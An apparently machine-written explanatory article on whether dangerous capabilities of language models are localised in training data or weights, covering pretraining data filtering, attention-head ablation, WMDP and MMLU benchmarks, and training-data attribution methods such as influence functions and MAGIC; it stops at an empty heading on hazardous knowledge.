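# Whether dangerous capabilities are localised or diffuse in training data and weights

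## What it means for a capability to be localised

A capability of a large language model is localised if someone can remove it by cutting out a small, identifiable part of either the training data, which is the text the model learned from, or the trained network. If no such part exists, the capability is diffuse. The distinction matters most for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could substantially help someone cause serious harm, such as giving expert help with biological weapons. A model with that ability also has a lot of ordinary biological knowledge, which its developers want to keep. Whether they can remove the ability without losing that knowledge depends on how closely the two are connected in the text and in the network.

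### Training, weights and gradients

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. Training leaves behind only these billions of unlabelled numbers, so a developer cannot search the finished model for documents to remove.

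Pretraining is the long first stage in which the weights get their values. They start out random. The model receives a passage, predicts each token from the ones before it, and gets a penalty for each prediction. This penalty, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

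new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program then repeats the process with the next batch of text. Even the research models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which were not meant to compete with commercial models, had 6.9 billion weights and were pretrained on 550 billion tokens.

Text shapes a model only through these gradients. In one version of their experiment in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) discarded the gradient for tokens about medicine, so their models could use those tokens as context but were not trained to predict them. Ordinary pretraining does not constrain where a model stores what it learns. Any batch can change any weight, and nobody reserves one region for virology and another for cookery, so any organisation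 in the finished network arises without a plan.

Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model with a much smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, or to teach a model to refuse certain requests. In Rathi and Radford's account, models acquire capabilities more or less indiscriminately during pretraining, and later training brings them out in a form that people can use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. Whether dangerous capabilities are localised in training data is therefore mostly a question about pretraining data.

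### Two removal tests

A capability is *localised in data* if removing a small, identifiable part of the training data before training prevents the capability and leaves others intact. It is *localised in weights* if deleting a small, identifiable part of the network removes the capability and leaves others intact. A capability is *diffuse* in the data or weights if no such part exists there.

The experiment on data takes a lot of compute because it requires training a model twice. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, pretrained pairs of models, one on the full data and one on data from which a classifier had removed harmful documents. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples, so the filtered model did not see less text.

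Testing the weights takes far less compute, since the model already exists. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, has 1,024 attention heads. Setting the output of five of them to zero cut the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by about 41 percentage points, and its average on four general benchmarks by about one point. By the definition above, the mathematical capability is localised, or at least a large share of it is.

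There is no agreed threshold for how small a part of the weights or data must be for a capability to count as localised, and the answer can depend on the unit. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), a study of image models, found that memorised examples were dispersed over many layers but sat in only a few neurons within those layers, so they were diffuse by layer but localised by neuron. The unit matters for data too. The stricter of O'Brien and colleagues' two filters dropped 8.42% of pretraining documents, which is a modest share but amounts to tens of millions of documents in a corpus of hundreds of millions. The filtering also erred on the side of removing too much, and what a filter removes is at best an upper limit on the text that a capability needs.

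A part can also be small but very hard to find. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned from English documents containing occasional French phrases, and that users could still get basic French out of it. The French was a small fraction of the data, but it was scattered through pages that any document classifier would have labelled English. Influence functions are one attempt to find such data. They estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted for less.

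For weights, *LACUNA* (2026) points out that researchers have no ground truth about which parameters hold a piece of knowledge, so comparing localisation methods with each other measures only their agreement. Chang, Thomason and Jia, in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tried two ways around this problem. They planted new information in weights they had chosen and checked whether the methods could find it. They also switched off the neurons a method had identified and measured how much of a memorised text disappeared. This second check is a removal test in the sense used here.

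Even when a capability's location is known, researchers need to check separately whether removing it damages other abilities. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an experiment that controlled which gradients reached which weights, to steer repeated texts into one set of neurons and everything else into another. Deleting the neurons meant for memorisation still damaged the model's performance on text outside its training set, because part of its general ability had come to depend on them. The damage grew as training went on. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, is another reason to expect collateral damage.

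Passing the test shows that the part is necessary for the ability, not that it is sufficient. When Bair and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the task's own heads and switching off most of the others, performance was poor because much of the computation happens elsewhere. A developer who wants to remove an ability may only need to find a necessary part. But an ability can vanish from a benchmark either because the network has lost the knowledge or because it can no longer access knowledge that is still there. In the second case, someone with access to the weights might restore the ability with a little fine-tuning, and researchers run tampering tests to check for this.

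Whether a capability is localised in the training data is independent of whether it is localised in the weights. In a restaurant analogy, the staff are the weights and the things they learned from are the training data.

| | Localised in weights | Diffuse in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Localised in data | The house sauce. One cook learned it from one letter. Had the letter gone astray there would be no sauce, and if the cook leaves, the sauce goes and the rest of the menu stays. | The new till. Everyone learned it at one training morning. Without that morning nobody could work it, but now no single departure makes any difference. |
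| Diffuse in data | Choosing wine. One waiter learned it from thousands of bottles. No particular bottle mattered, but the skill leaves with the waiter. | Getting through a busy evening. Everyone learned it, from every shift. There is no shift to cancel and nobody whose departure would end it. |

Arithmetic in language models may well be diffuse in the training data but localised in the weights. Sums and quantities appear in all kinds of text, so removing a few documents would hardly prevent a model from learning to add. Yet Bair and colleagues found that two attention heads out of 1,024 accounted for most of the loss on the mathematics problems. The opposite case, where a capability is localised in the data but diffuse in the weights, is awkward for safety because a developer can act before training but has no small part of the model to remove afterwards.

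### Facts, skills and dispositions

People use the word "capability" for at least three things. A fact is information a model can reproduce, such as the name of the protein a certain gene encodes. A skill is a procedure it can carry out, such as long division or planning a multi-step laboratory experiment. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing requests or being rude.

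A model can have the facts about a skill without having the skill. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 the start of a sentence about PEMDAS, the school mnemonic for the order of operations in arithmetic, and it spelled out the mnemonic correctly. Asked to complete (1 + 1) × 2, it wrote 3. Models have long been able to do that sum, but the gap between stating a rule and applying it is general.

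A model's disposition to help also varies separately from its knowledge. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology, measuring hazardous knowledge, resistance to persistent attempts to elicit help, and how usable the output was when the model did help. Across models, the correlations between these measurements ranged from about 0.33 to 0.56. These figures are imprecise because the sample is small, but models with comparable knowledge clearly differed in resistance, so a refusal is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

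Capabilities probably also differ in how localised they are. A specialist fact may appear in only a handful of documents, whereas planning appears in recipes, engineering manuals and travel guides, and rudeness appears everywhere. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for why their own filtering durably suppressed knowledge related to biological threats, while other groups that filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to attack. They conjecture that precise knowledge arises only from a small subset of documents, so filtering can prevent it, whereas a propensity such as toxicity does not require precise knowledge.

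The wider evidence only partly fits this. Casper and colleagues surveyed the published experiments and concluded that filtering out whole domains of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, but that filtering for simple propensities does not. They also listed niche science topics among the failures, although these should be the easiest case if precise facts appear in few documents. One possible explanation is that the surrounding science stays in the corpus, and a model can infer much of the filtered material from it.

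The pattern looks different in the weights. Bair and colleagues found a large and clean effect for mathematics, a skill, in Llama 3.1 8B. The effect for code generation was smaller, a drop of about 12 points. With the same method, they found only weak localisation for hazardous knowledge, and no method they tried produced a large drop. Mathematics, which seems hopeless to filter out of the data, was therefore easier to knock out of the network than hazardous knowledge. However, they looked only at attention heads, and facts could be concentrated in another kind of component.

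Real dangerous capabilities combine facts, skills and dispositions. Expert help with a weapon, for example, requires the relevant facts, the skill to put them in order, and a disposition to comply. Removing one indispensable ingredient could be enough to disable the capability, provided nobody can supply it from outside. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, lacked the facts but answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they still had the skill to use such facts.

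### WMDP, MMLU and what they leave out

Almost none of this research measures a dangerous capability directly. Researchers use a safer proxy because a public test made of truly hazardous questions would itself be dangerous, and the models that academic groups can afford to train are often too weak to show dangerous capabilities. They choose a forget domain, the subject that the model should lack, and a retain domain, everything it should still know. Rathi and Radford, whose largest model had 1.8 billion weights, used medicine as the forget domain and closely tracked biology, the part of the retain domain most at risk of being lost.

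The usual proxy for weapons knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its first version has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Specialists wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the whole set cost over $200,000. The questions deliberately cover only precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, which are more specialised than the content of a general biology course but less harmful than a recipe. The hope is that a model without this knowledge will also lack the dangerous information.

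For everything else, researchers use MMLU, a test that Hendrycks and colleagues built in 2020. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, again with four options each. In removal experiments, researchers use it mainly to check what knowledge the model has kept. The average score can hide damage to subjects close to the forget domain, so O'Brien and colleagues reported 53 subjects without biology separately from school and college biology. The biology subjects are the harder test of whether a method spares other knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged performance in chemistry and biology.

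A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can pick out a correct statement, not whether it can plan a project, recover when a step fails, use software tools or interpret a photograph of a failed experiment. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to be of much help, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

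A model's benchmark score can greatly overstate how much it helps people do laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that early in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial that summer, in which 153 novices attempted virology-related laboratory work. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within what chance would produce. The group with models seemed to get somewhat further through the intermediate steps. These results are for mid-2025 models, and stronger ones may do better.

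Low scores on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark such as WMDP can also mislead researchers about where that knowledge is located. In two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found a single attention head whose removal reduced WMDP accuracy to the level of guessing without harming performance on three general benchmarks. Removing it also reduced MMLU accuracy to guessing, so the head apparently handled multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject.

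Guessing also complicates the arithmetic. With four options, a model that knows nothing should still get 25%, so raw accuracy understates how much a removal achieved. Researchers can correct for this with a chance-adjusted score:

score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (baseline accuracy − chance)

The baseline is the same kind of model with nothing removed. A score of 1 means the model lost nothing, and 0 means it does no better than guessing. Suppose an unfiltered model gets 65% on a four-option test, where guessing gets 25%, and a filtered one gets 35%. The score is (35 − 25) ÷ (65 − 25) = 0.25, so the filtered model keeps a quarter of the baseline's lead over guessing. Dividing the raw results, 35 ÷ 65, would give more than half.

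Correcting for chance can make a small change look large. Chen and colleagues reported that filtering reduced performance on WMDP questions by 33%, which corresponds to a fall in raw accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. The baseline model was less than nine percentage points above chance, so an error of 0.4 points in the filtered model's accuracy changes the score by almost 0.05.

The formula also assumes that a model with no relevant knowledge scores 25%, but on the biology part of WMDP it may score higher. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. With the hypothetical baseline of 65%, this strategy would give a chance-adjusted score of 0.53 without any knowledge of biology. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second set of 1,076 questions in which the model rates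 each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives.

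## How training data attribution works

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given model behaviour. To find out whether a capability is localised in the data, a researcher could score every document and check whether the high scores are concentrated in a few of them, rather than guessing which documents matter, filtering them out and retraining. This only works if the scores predict how the behaviour would change if the model were trained without those documents.

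### Retraining without one example

The ideal is leave-one-out retraining. A researcher trains one model on all the data and another on everything except a single example, z. The researcher then compares their losses on a query, z′, which is a piece of text that shows the behaviour of interest:

effect of removing z = L(z′; weights trained without z) − L(z′; weights trained on everything)

L is the loss. A positive result means that the model predicts the query worse without z, so z helped.

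Retraining the model without each example in turn takes one run per example, which is impractical for a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check on just 50 examples, from a training set of 1,024 short texts, that took 2,550 training runs of GPT-2. Most of those runs were repeats to average out chance, because two models trained on the same data still differ if the data come in a different order. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) estimates that halving the error takes about four times as many models. A more basic problem, raised in *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024), is that removing one example out of billions is unlikely to make a statistically significant difference to a model, so that example's individual contribution may not be a meaningful quantity.

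### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) gives the derivation.

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise J, the average loss over n examples. Now give example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

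J(θ) + ε L(z; θ)

Nothing changes when ε = 0, but when ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which has the same effect as removing z. The next step is to work out how the best weights change as ε moves away from zero.

At a minimum the loss has no slope in any direction, so its gradient (written ∇) is zero:

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z; θ) = 0

This has to remain true as ε changes, with θ shifting to compensate. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

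H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. For every pair of weights, it gives how much the slope along one weight changes when the other moves. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss, and setting ε to −1/n gives the predicted effect of removal. The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so researchers usually drop it. What remains is the influence function:

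I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

From right to left, ∇L(z) measures how strongly and in which direction the training example pushes each weight. H⁻¹ converts that push into how far the weights move, given how much moving them would raise the loss on the rest of the data. ∇L(z′) measures how sensitive the query's loss is to each weight, and the ᵀ means that these sensitivities are multiplied entry by entry with the weight changes and the results added up.

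A model with a single weight shows why H matters. Suppose the query's gradient is 0.6, the training example's gradient is 0.5, and n = 100. If H is 2, the influence is 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.15, and removing the example should raise the query's loss by 0.15 ÷ 100 = 0.0015. If H is 0.1, the influence is 3 and the predicted rise is 0.03, twenty times as much. The rise is larger because the other examples barely constrain the weight, so removing this one moves it a long way.

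H is too large to compute for a language model. It has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for the 6.9-billion-weight models of O'Brien and colleagues. It may also lack a usable inverse, because a real network's loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Practical methods therefore replace H with something simpler or follow the training run instead.

### Five methods and their costs

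Gradient similarity simply leaves H out. An example scores highly if its gradient points the same way as the query's.

TrackStar first compresses each gradient, a list of perhaps a hundred million numbers, with a random projection that roughly preserves how well any two gradients align. In place of H, it uses a matrix that captures how the entries of the compressed gradients vary together. This gives less weight to directions that would otherwise dominate every score, such as those common to all the queries.

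EK-FAC approximates the real curvature more closely. It replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative curvature, and adds a small constant so that the matrix can be inverted. It also ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it treats the inputs as statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs, so two smaller matrices can replace one very large one. K-FAC is the same method without a final correction.

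SOURCE and MAGIC follow the training run, so they do not need to assume that it reached a minimum. SOURCE, introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), divides the run into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids that simplification. It starts from the query's loss at the end of training and works backwards through every update, calculating at each step how the final loss would have changed if an example in that batch had counted for slightly more or less. Adding up an example's effects across steps gives the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to that example's weight. Predicting the effect of removing the example entirely still requires a linear extrapolation from a small reduction in its weight to zero weight.

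| Method | Snapshots of the model needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | The final one | One gradient per training example |
| TrackStar | The final one | An extra pass over the training data; the stored gradients then serve any number of queries |
| EK-FAC | The final one | Extra passes over the data, and many times the memory of the model itself |
| SOURCE | A few (six in the experiments of Bae and colleagues) | The cost of EK-FAC multiplied by the number of snapshots |
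| MAGIC | The whole run, stored or recomputed | Three to five times the cost of training, for every query |

MAGIC is relatively fast for a single query. On a small image classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom needed 15 minutes on one GPU, while EK-FAC took at least twenty times as long. But characterising a capability takes many queries, and MAGIC needs more computation for each one unless the researcher averages them into a single query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) is an attempt to recover the scores for many queries at once.

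SOURCE and MAGIC also need snapshots of the model from during training. The developers of Llama and Qwen release only final weights, so outsiders can apply them to their own fine-tuning of these models but not to the pretraining.

### How well the scores predict retraining

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared four of these methods in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source library they have also used to attribute biosecurity knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and retrained it 400 times on altered versions of the data. For each of 50 queries, they added up the scores of the individual examples to predict how each retrained model would do, then compared the predicted ranking of the models with the actual one. On a rank correlation scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is chance, MAGIC reached 0.983, SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257 and TrackStar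 0.184.

So the methods that scale best to a large corpus are only slightly better than nothing. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because Quirke and colleagues followed the set-up of Ilyas and Engstrom, in which the retrained models share their starting weights and data order with the original. MAGIC predicts how that specific run would have changed, whereas SOURCE estimates an average over possible runs.

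MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because its linear approximation moves further from the true curve. Ilyas and Engstrom got nearly perfect predictions when they dropped a random 1% of the data, and worse ones at 20%. O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter dropped more than 8% of documents and selected them by topic, which changes the data far more unevenly than dropping a random 8%.

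The bigger problem is that these results come from fine-tuning, while models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small models trained from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by at least 0.4% per step, which compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, and almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 to 0.22, indistinguishable from chance in a test that small.

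Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues attributed four 100-step windows in the larger of their two models (152 million weights) and got correlations from 0.86 to 0.99. This makes MAGIC useful for learning which data matter at a given stage of training, but nobody can yet trust its ranking over a whole pretraining run.

### Unfinished training and random variation

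The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far. Without a minimum, the gradient is not zero and the next steps of the derivation do not hold. The usual fixes, such as the Gauss-Newton matrix and the added constant, make the formula computable, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that these fixes also shift what it estimates away from the leave-one-out effect.

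The best way to avoid assuming that training has converged is to differentiate through the training process, as SOURCE and MAGIC do. This also handles training in stages, where a model may have partly forgotten the early data by the end. Bae and colleagues partly defend the ordinary influence function too, by showing that, with a damping constant added, it approximates SOURCE with a single segment. This justification doesn't require convergence, but it depends on the assumption that gradients and curvature stayed constant throughout the run.

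Random variation between training runs is harder to remove. Bae and colleagues note that the noise from retraining often drowns out the effect of removing one example. Researchers can average over many runs, which takes a lot of compute, or fix the starting weights and data order, as Ilyas and Engstrom do. Fixing them removes the noise but measures an example's effect only in that particular run. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09, although the same kinds of text held most of the extreme scores in each run. A developer choosing what to filter from the next model's training data needs a ranking that carries over to that model, and a ranking of individual examples apparently does not.

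Attribution methods can disagree even when they are all accurate. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an image classifier simple enough to compute the effects of training examples exactly. The rankings of those examples still changed when they measured a different behaviour, or removed an example instead of giving it more weight. A method can therefore be accurate about a query's loss but misleading about the ability the query was meant to represent.

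### Removing a property and looking for its source

Predicting small changes in loss is a different task from finding the documents behind an ability. Sindlinger and colleagues tested the second task directly. They picked a property, removed every sentence they could find that carried it, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained. They kept the queries that only the full model answered correctly, because the removed sentences must have mattered for those. They then checked whether influence scores, computed on the full model, identified the removed sentences.

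The properties were four points of English grammar and a large set of facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. The models were GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To isolate each property, the researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence ("The boy hurt himself") minus their influence on an incorrect version ("The boy hurt herself").

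On average, the right sentences scored higher, but the success of individual searches varied a lot. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the construction. For words like "anymore", which need a negative context, the best figure was 51%, and for reflexives like "himself" it was 30%. Results for facts were also weak, at no more than 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest. A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other properties.

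Many of the apparent misses were relevant in another way. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it plausibly helps a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, 66% of the top ten sentences K-FAC found for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one half of the pair, such as Paris without France, while 19% mentioned both. This could be a failure of the method, or the model may have learned partly from such sentences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it removed the sentences as a group and did not measure what each one contributed.

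The filtering also had less effect on facts than one might expect. The Wikipedia model correctly recalled roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, or about a fifth. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong and the other 400 or so right. The filter will have missed some wordings, and some answers can be guessed, but deleting the sentences that state a fact is evidently not always enough to remove it from the model.

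### Why a low score does not mean diffuse

Suppose a model learns a fact only if at least three training documents state it, and 20 do. Removing any one of them leaves 19, so the model still learns the fact, and each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero. The model would still learn the fact if 17 were removed, but not if 18 were, because only two would remain.

This fact meets the definition of localisation in data, because only twenty documents out of hundreds of millions are responsible for it, and removing them would eliminate it without affecting anything else. Yet each document's individual score would be near zero, so a researcher who looked only at those scores might conclude that the knowledge was diffuse. A researcher cannot tell the two cases apart from individual scores alone, because a truly diffuse skill, to which a million documents each contribute a little, would also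 produce near-zero scores.

All five methods predict the effect of removing a group of documents by adding up the effects of removing each one. For the 20 documents, that sum is zero, even though removing all of them would prevent the model from learning the fact. The sum can also be too high. If exactly three documents stated the fact, removing any one would prevent the model from learning it, so each would score 1 and the total would be 3, even though only one fact would be lost.

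The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit fairly by averaging what a document contributes over every order in which the documents could be added. By symmetry, each of the 20 would get one twentieth. But as Quirke and colleagues point out, computing it exactly means retraining on every subset of the data. For 20 documents alone, that is 2²⁰, or more than a million, runs.

Real networks do not have a sharp threshold, so real scores are rarely exactly zero, but redundancy still makes some methods much less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-weight model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one, and varied the number of documents per fact. They then measured the share of the right documents that a method placed at the top of its ranking. As the number of documents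 per fact rose from one to 50, this share fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, another method based on compressed gradients.

Part of the trouble comes from the loss function. If a model gives probability p to the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p. At p = 0.99 that factor is 0.01, so a token that the model already predicts confidently has almost no gradient, even if it states the fact. The signal from the few useful tokens is also diluted by all the other tokens in the document. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, which improved recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points depending on the method. On a separate benchmark they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. Factual accuracy fell by 30% with EK-FAC's original ranking and by 46% with both changes.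 Better scores can evidently find more of the redundant documents, but their importance became clear only when they were removed together.

### Scoring and removing groups

One remedy is to add a term to the formula for the interaction between each pair of examples in a group. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) does this, and its estimates match the results of retraining without the group substantially better than simple sums do, across six combinations of dataset and model. This should help with mild overlap, but it would not solve the case of the 20 documents, where removing any two also changes nothing.

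The alternative is to choose plausible groups in advance, remove each one whole, and retrain. Lee and colleagues did this with the four formats of their synthetic arithmetic data. They took the larger model when it could solve only a few of the 200 test problems, continued training with one format missing, and compared the result with removing the same amount of text at random. With random removals, the model solved 148 problems on average. Without the worked examples, which set out each step of a calculation, it solved none. Removing any other arithmetic format lowered the score by at most 22 problems.

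The average score of the worked examples had been close to zero because they were heavily overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks of text, so their positive and negative scores largely cancelled. Summing the scores would have badly understated how much the model depended on these examples. But the test problems used the same layout as the worked examples, so some of what the model lost may have been familiarity with the format rather than skill at arithmetic.

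Removing a group can also mislead if the group is incomplete. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for each of four language models, looking for examples that affected whether the model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers shifted the behaviour reliably, and by more than rewriting the answers in random examples did. The selected examples were therefore relevant, but the models did not depend on them. Redundancy would explain this, if the remaining 97.5% of the data trained much the same behaviour. In the 20-document case, a researcher who found and removed only 15 of the documents would likewise see little effect.

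## Which documents attribution points to

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to compute influence functions for large language models. They used EK-FAC on four models, with 810 million to 52 billion weights, and scored millions of pretraining passages of 512 tokens each. Their queries ranged from a definition of inflation to role-play. Among other things, they asked whether an output depends on a few passages or many.

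Influence was concentrated, but still spread over many passages. For the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query, compared with 1% if influence were spread evenly. In a scan of five million passages, the top 1% is 50,000 passages. Grosse and colleagues call the top 1%'s share a crude measure because it ignores negative scores, and they suspect that it understates the concentration.

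The individual scores were also small. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the output by e, or about 2.7. For the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted with the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, a score that corresponds to an increase in probability of about 10%. They concluded that the model had learned these outputs from many passages together. This is consistent with a diffuse ability, but also with a fact that appears in many documents.

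### Facts

For simple factual queries, the top 100 passages often contained the information needed, whatever the size of the model. One query was "Inflation is often measured using", which the model completes with "the Consumer Price Index". For the largest model, a highly ranked passage came from an economics quiz that gave this answer. Its score was 0.055, so another copy of the passage would have raised the probability of the answer by less than 6%.

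Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and a sample of five million pretraining documents. For each model, they ranked the documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For each question, they then searched the top 500 documents for the answer.

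They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The larger model's questions were more obscure (one was about when the Beinecke Library opened), which probably explains the difference. Some of the documents were in Spanish or Portuguese, so an English keyword filter would have missed them.

A document's influence on one factual question usually did not predict its influence on another, so each fact seems to depend on its own set of documents. The strength of the top scores also varied a lot between factual questions. Ruis and colleagues read this as a sign that facts depend on rare, specific documents, which a random sample of the training data may miss. If so, some of the missing answers were probably in documents outside the sample.

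Part of the apparent spread of facts comes from the scoring. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten most influential sentences for each fact in their Wikipedia model and found that 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame a normalisation step that gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short sentence. Depending on the model and method, another 2% to 13% of the top sentences contained a phrase like "capital of" but neither of the two names in the fact. A developer who deleted the top-ranked sentences would therefore remove a lot of text that does not state the fact.

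### Skills

Ruis and colleagues' mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple linear equations. The top 500 documents contained the answers to only 7.4% of the questions for the smaller model and none for the larger one, even when the researchers counted intermediate steps spread over several documents. A partial search of the sample found such steps in lower-ranked documents for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

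The influential documents instead tended to show how to do the calculation. For slopes, they included a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line and a school exercise that states the formula. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. This correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, although the layout of the steps accounted for some of the correlation.

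Wikipedia and trivia pages were also more prominent for facts, while mathematics, scientific papers and code were more prominent for reasoning. Documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings about ten times as often as their share of the training data would predict. They were similarly common at the bottom, among the documents that made the correct reasoning less likely. Ruis and colleagues therefore suggest that training data need not cover every case, provided it shows the procedures well.

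The evidence is mixed on whether facts are more localised in the training data than skills. Relative to how much information an answer contained, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, especially in the larger model, which suggests that facts are more localised. But also in the larger model, the top-ranked documents held a slightly bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, which suggests the opposite. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over more documents. They also warn that the difference could be noise, since the top document for the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to the question.

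They acknowledge another possibility, that reasoning depends on documents so rare that their sample missed them. This seems unlikely for subtracting and multiplying small numbers. A more serious limitation is that they only ranked pretraining documents by influence and did not repeat pretraining without the procedural ones. They did check their method on a smaller scale. When they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained, accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones.

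The kind of document that ranks highly also depends on the size of the model. Grosse and colleagues used a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. For their smallest model, an influential passage was a legal argument about clips that hold up a lift. For their largest, it was a passage that calculates the average number of friends in a group. For code that searches a sorted list, the small model's passage just repeated the letters A, B and C, while the large model's was the same algorithm in another programming language. Grosse and colleagues picked these examples from near the top of the rankings, sometimes skipping a few, but they describe the shift from shared words to shared themes as one of their most consistent findings. This shift makes filtering harder, because the documents that influence a large model may share few words with the behaviour a developer wants to prevent.

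### Hazardous knowledge

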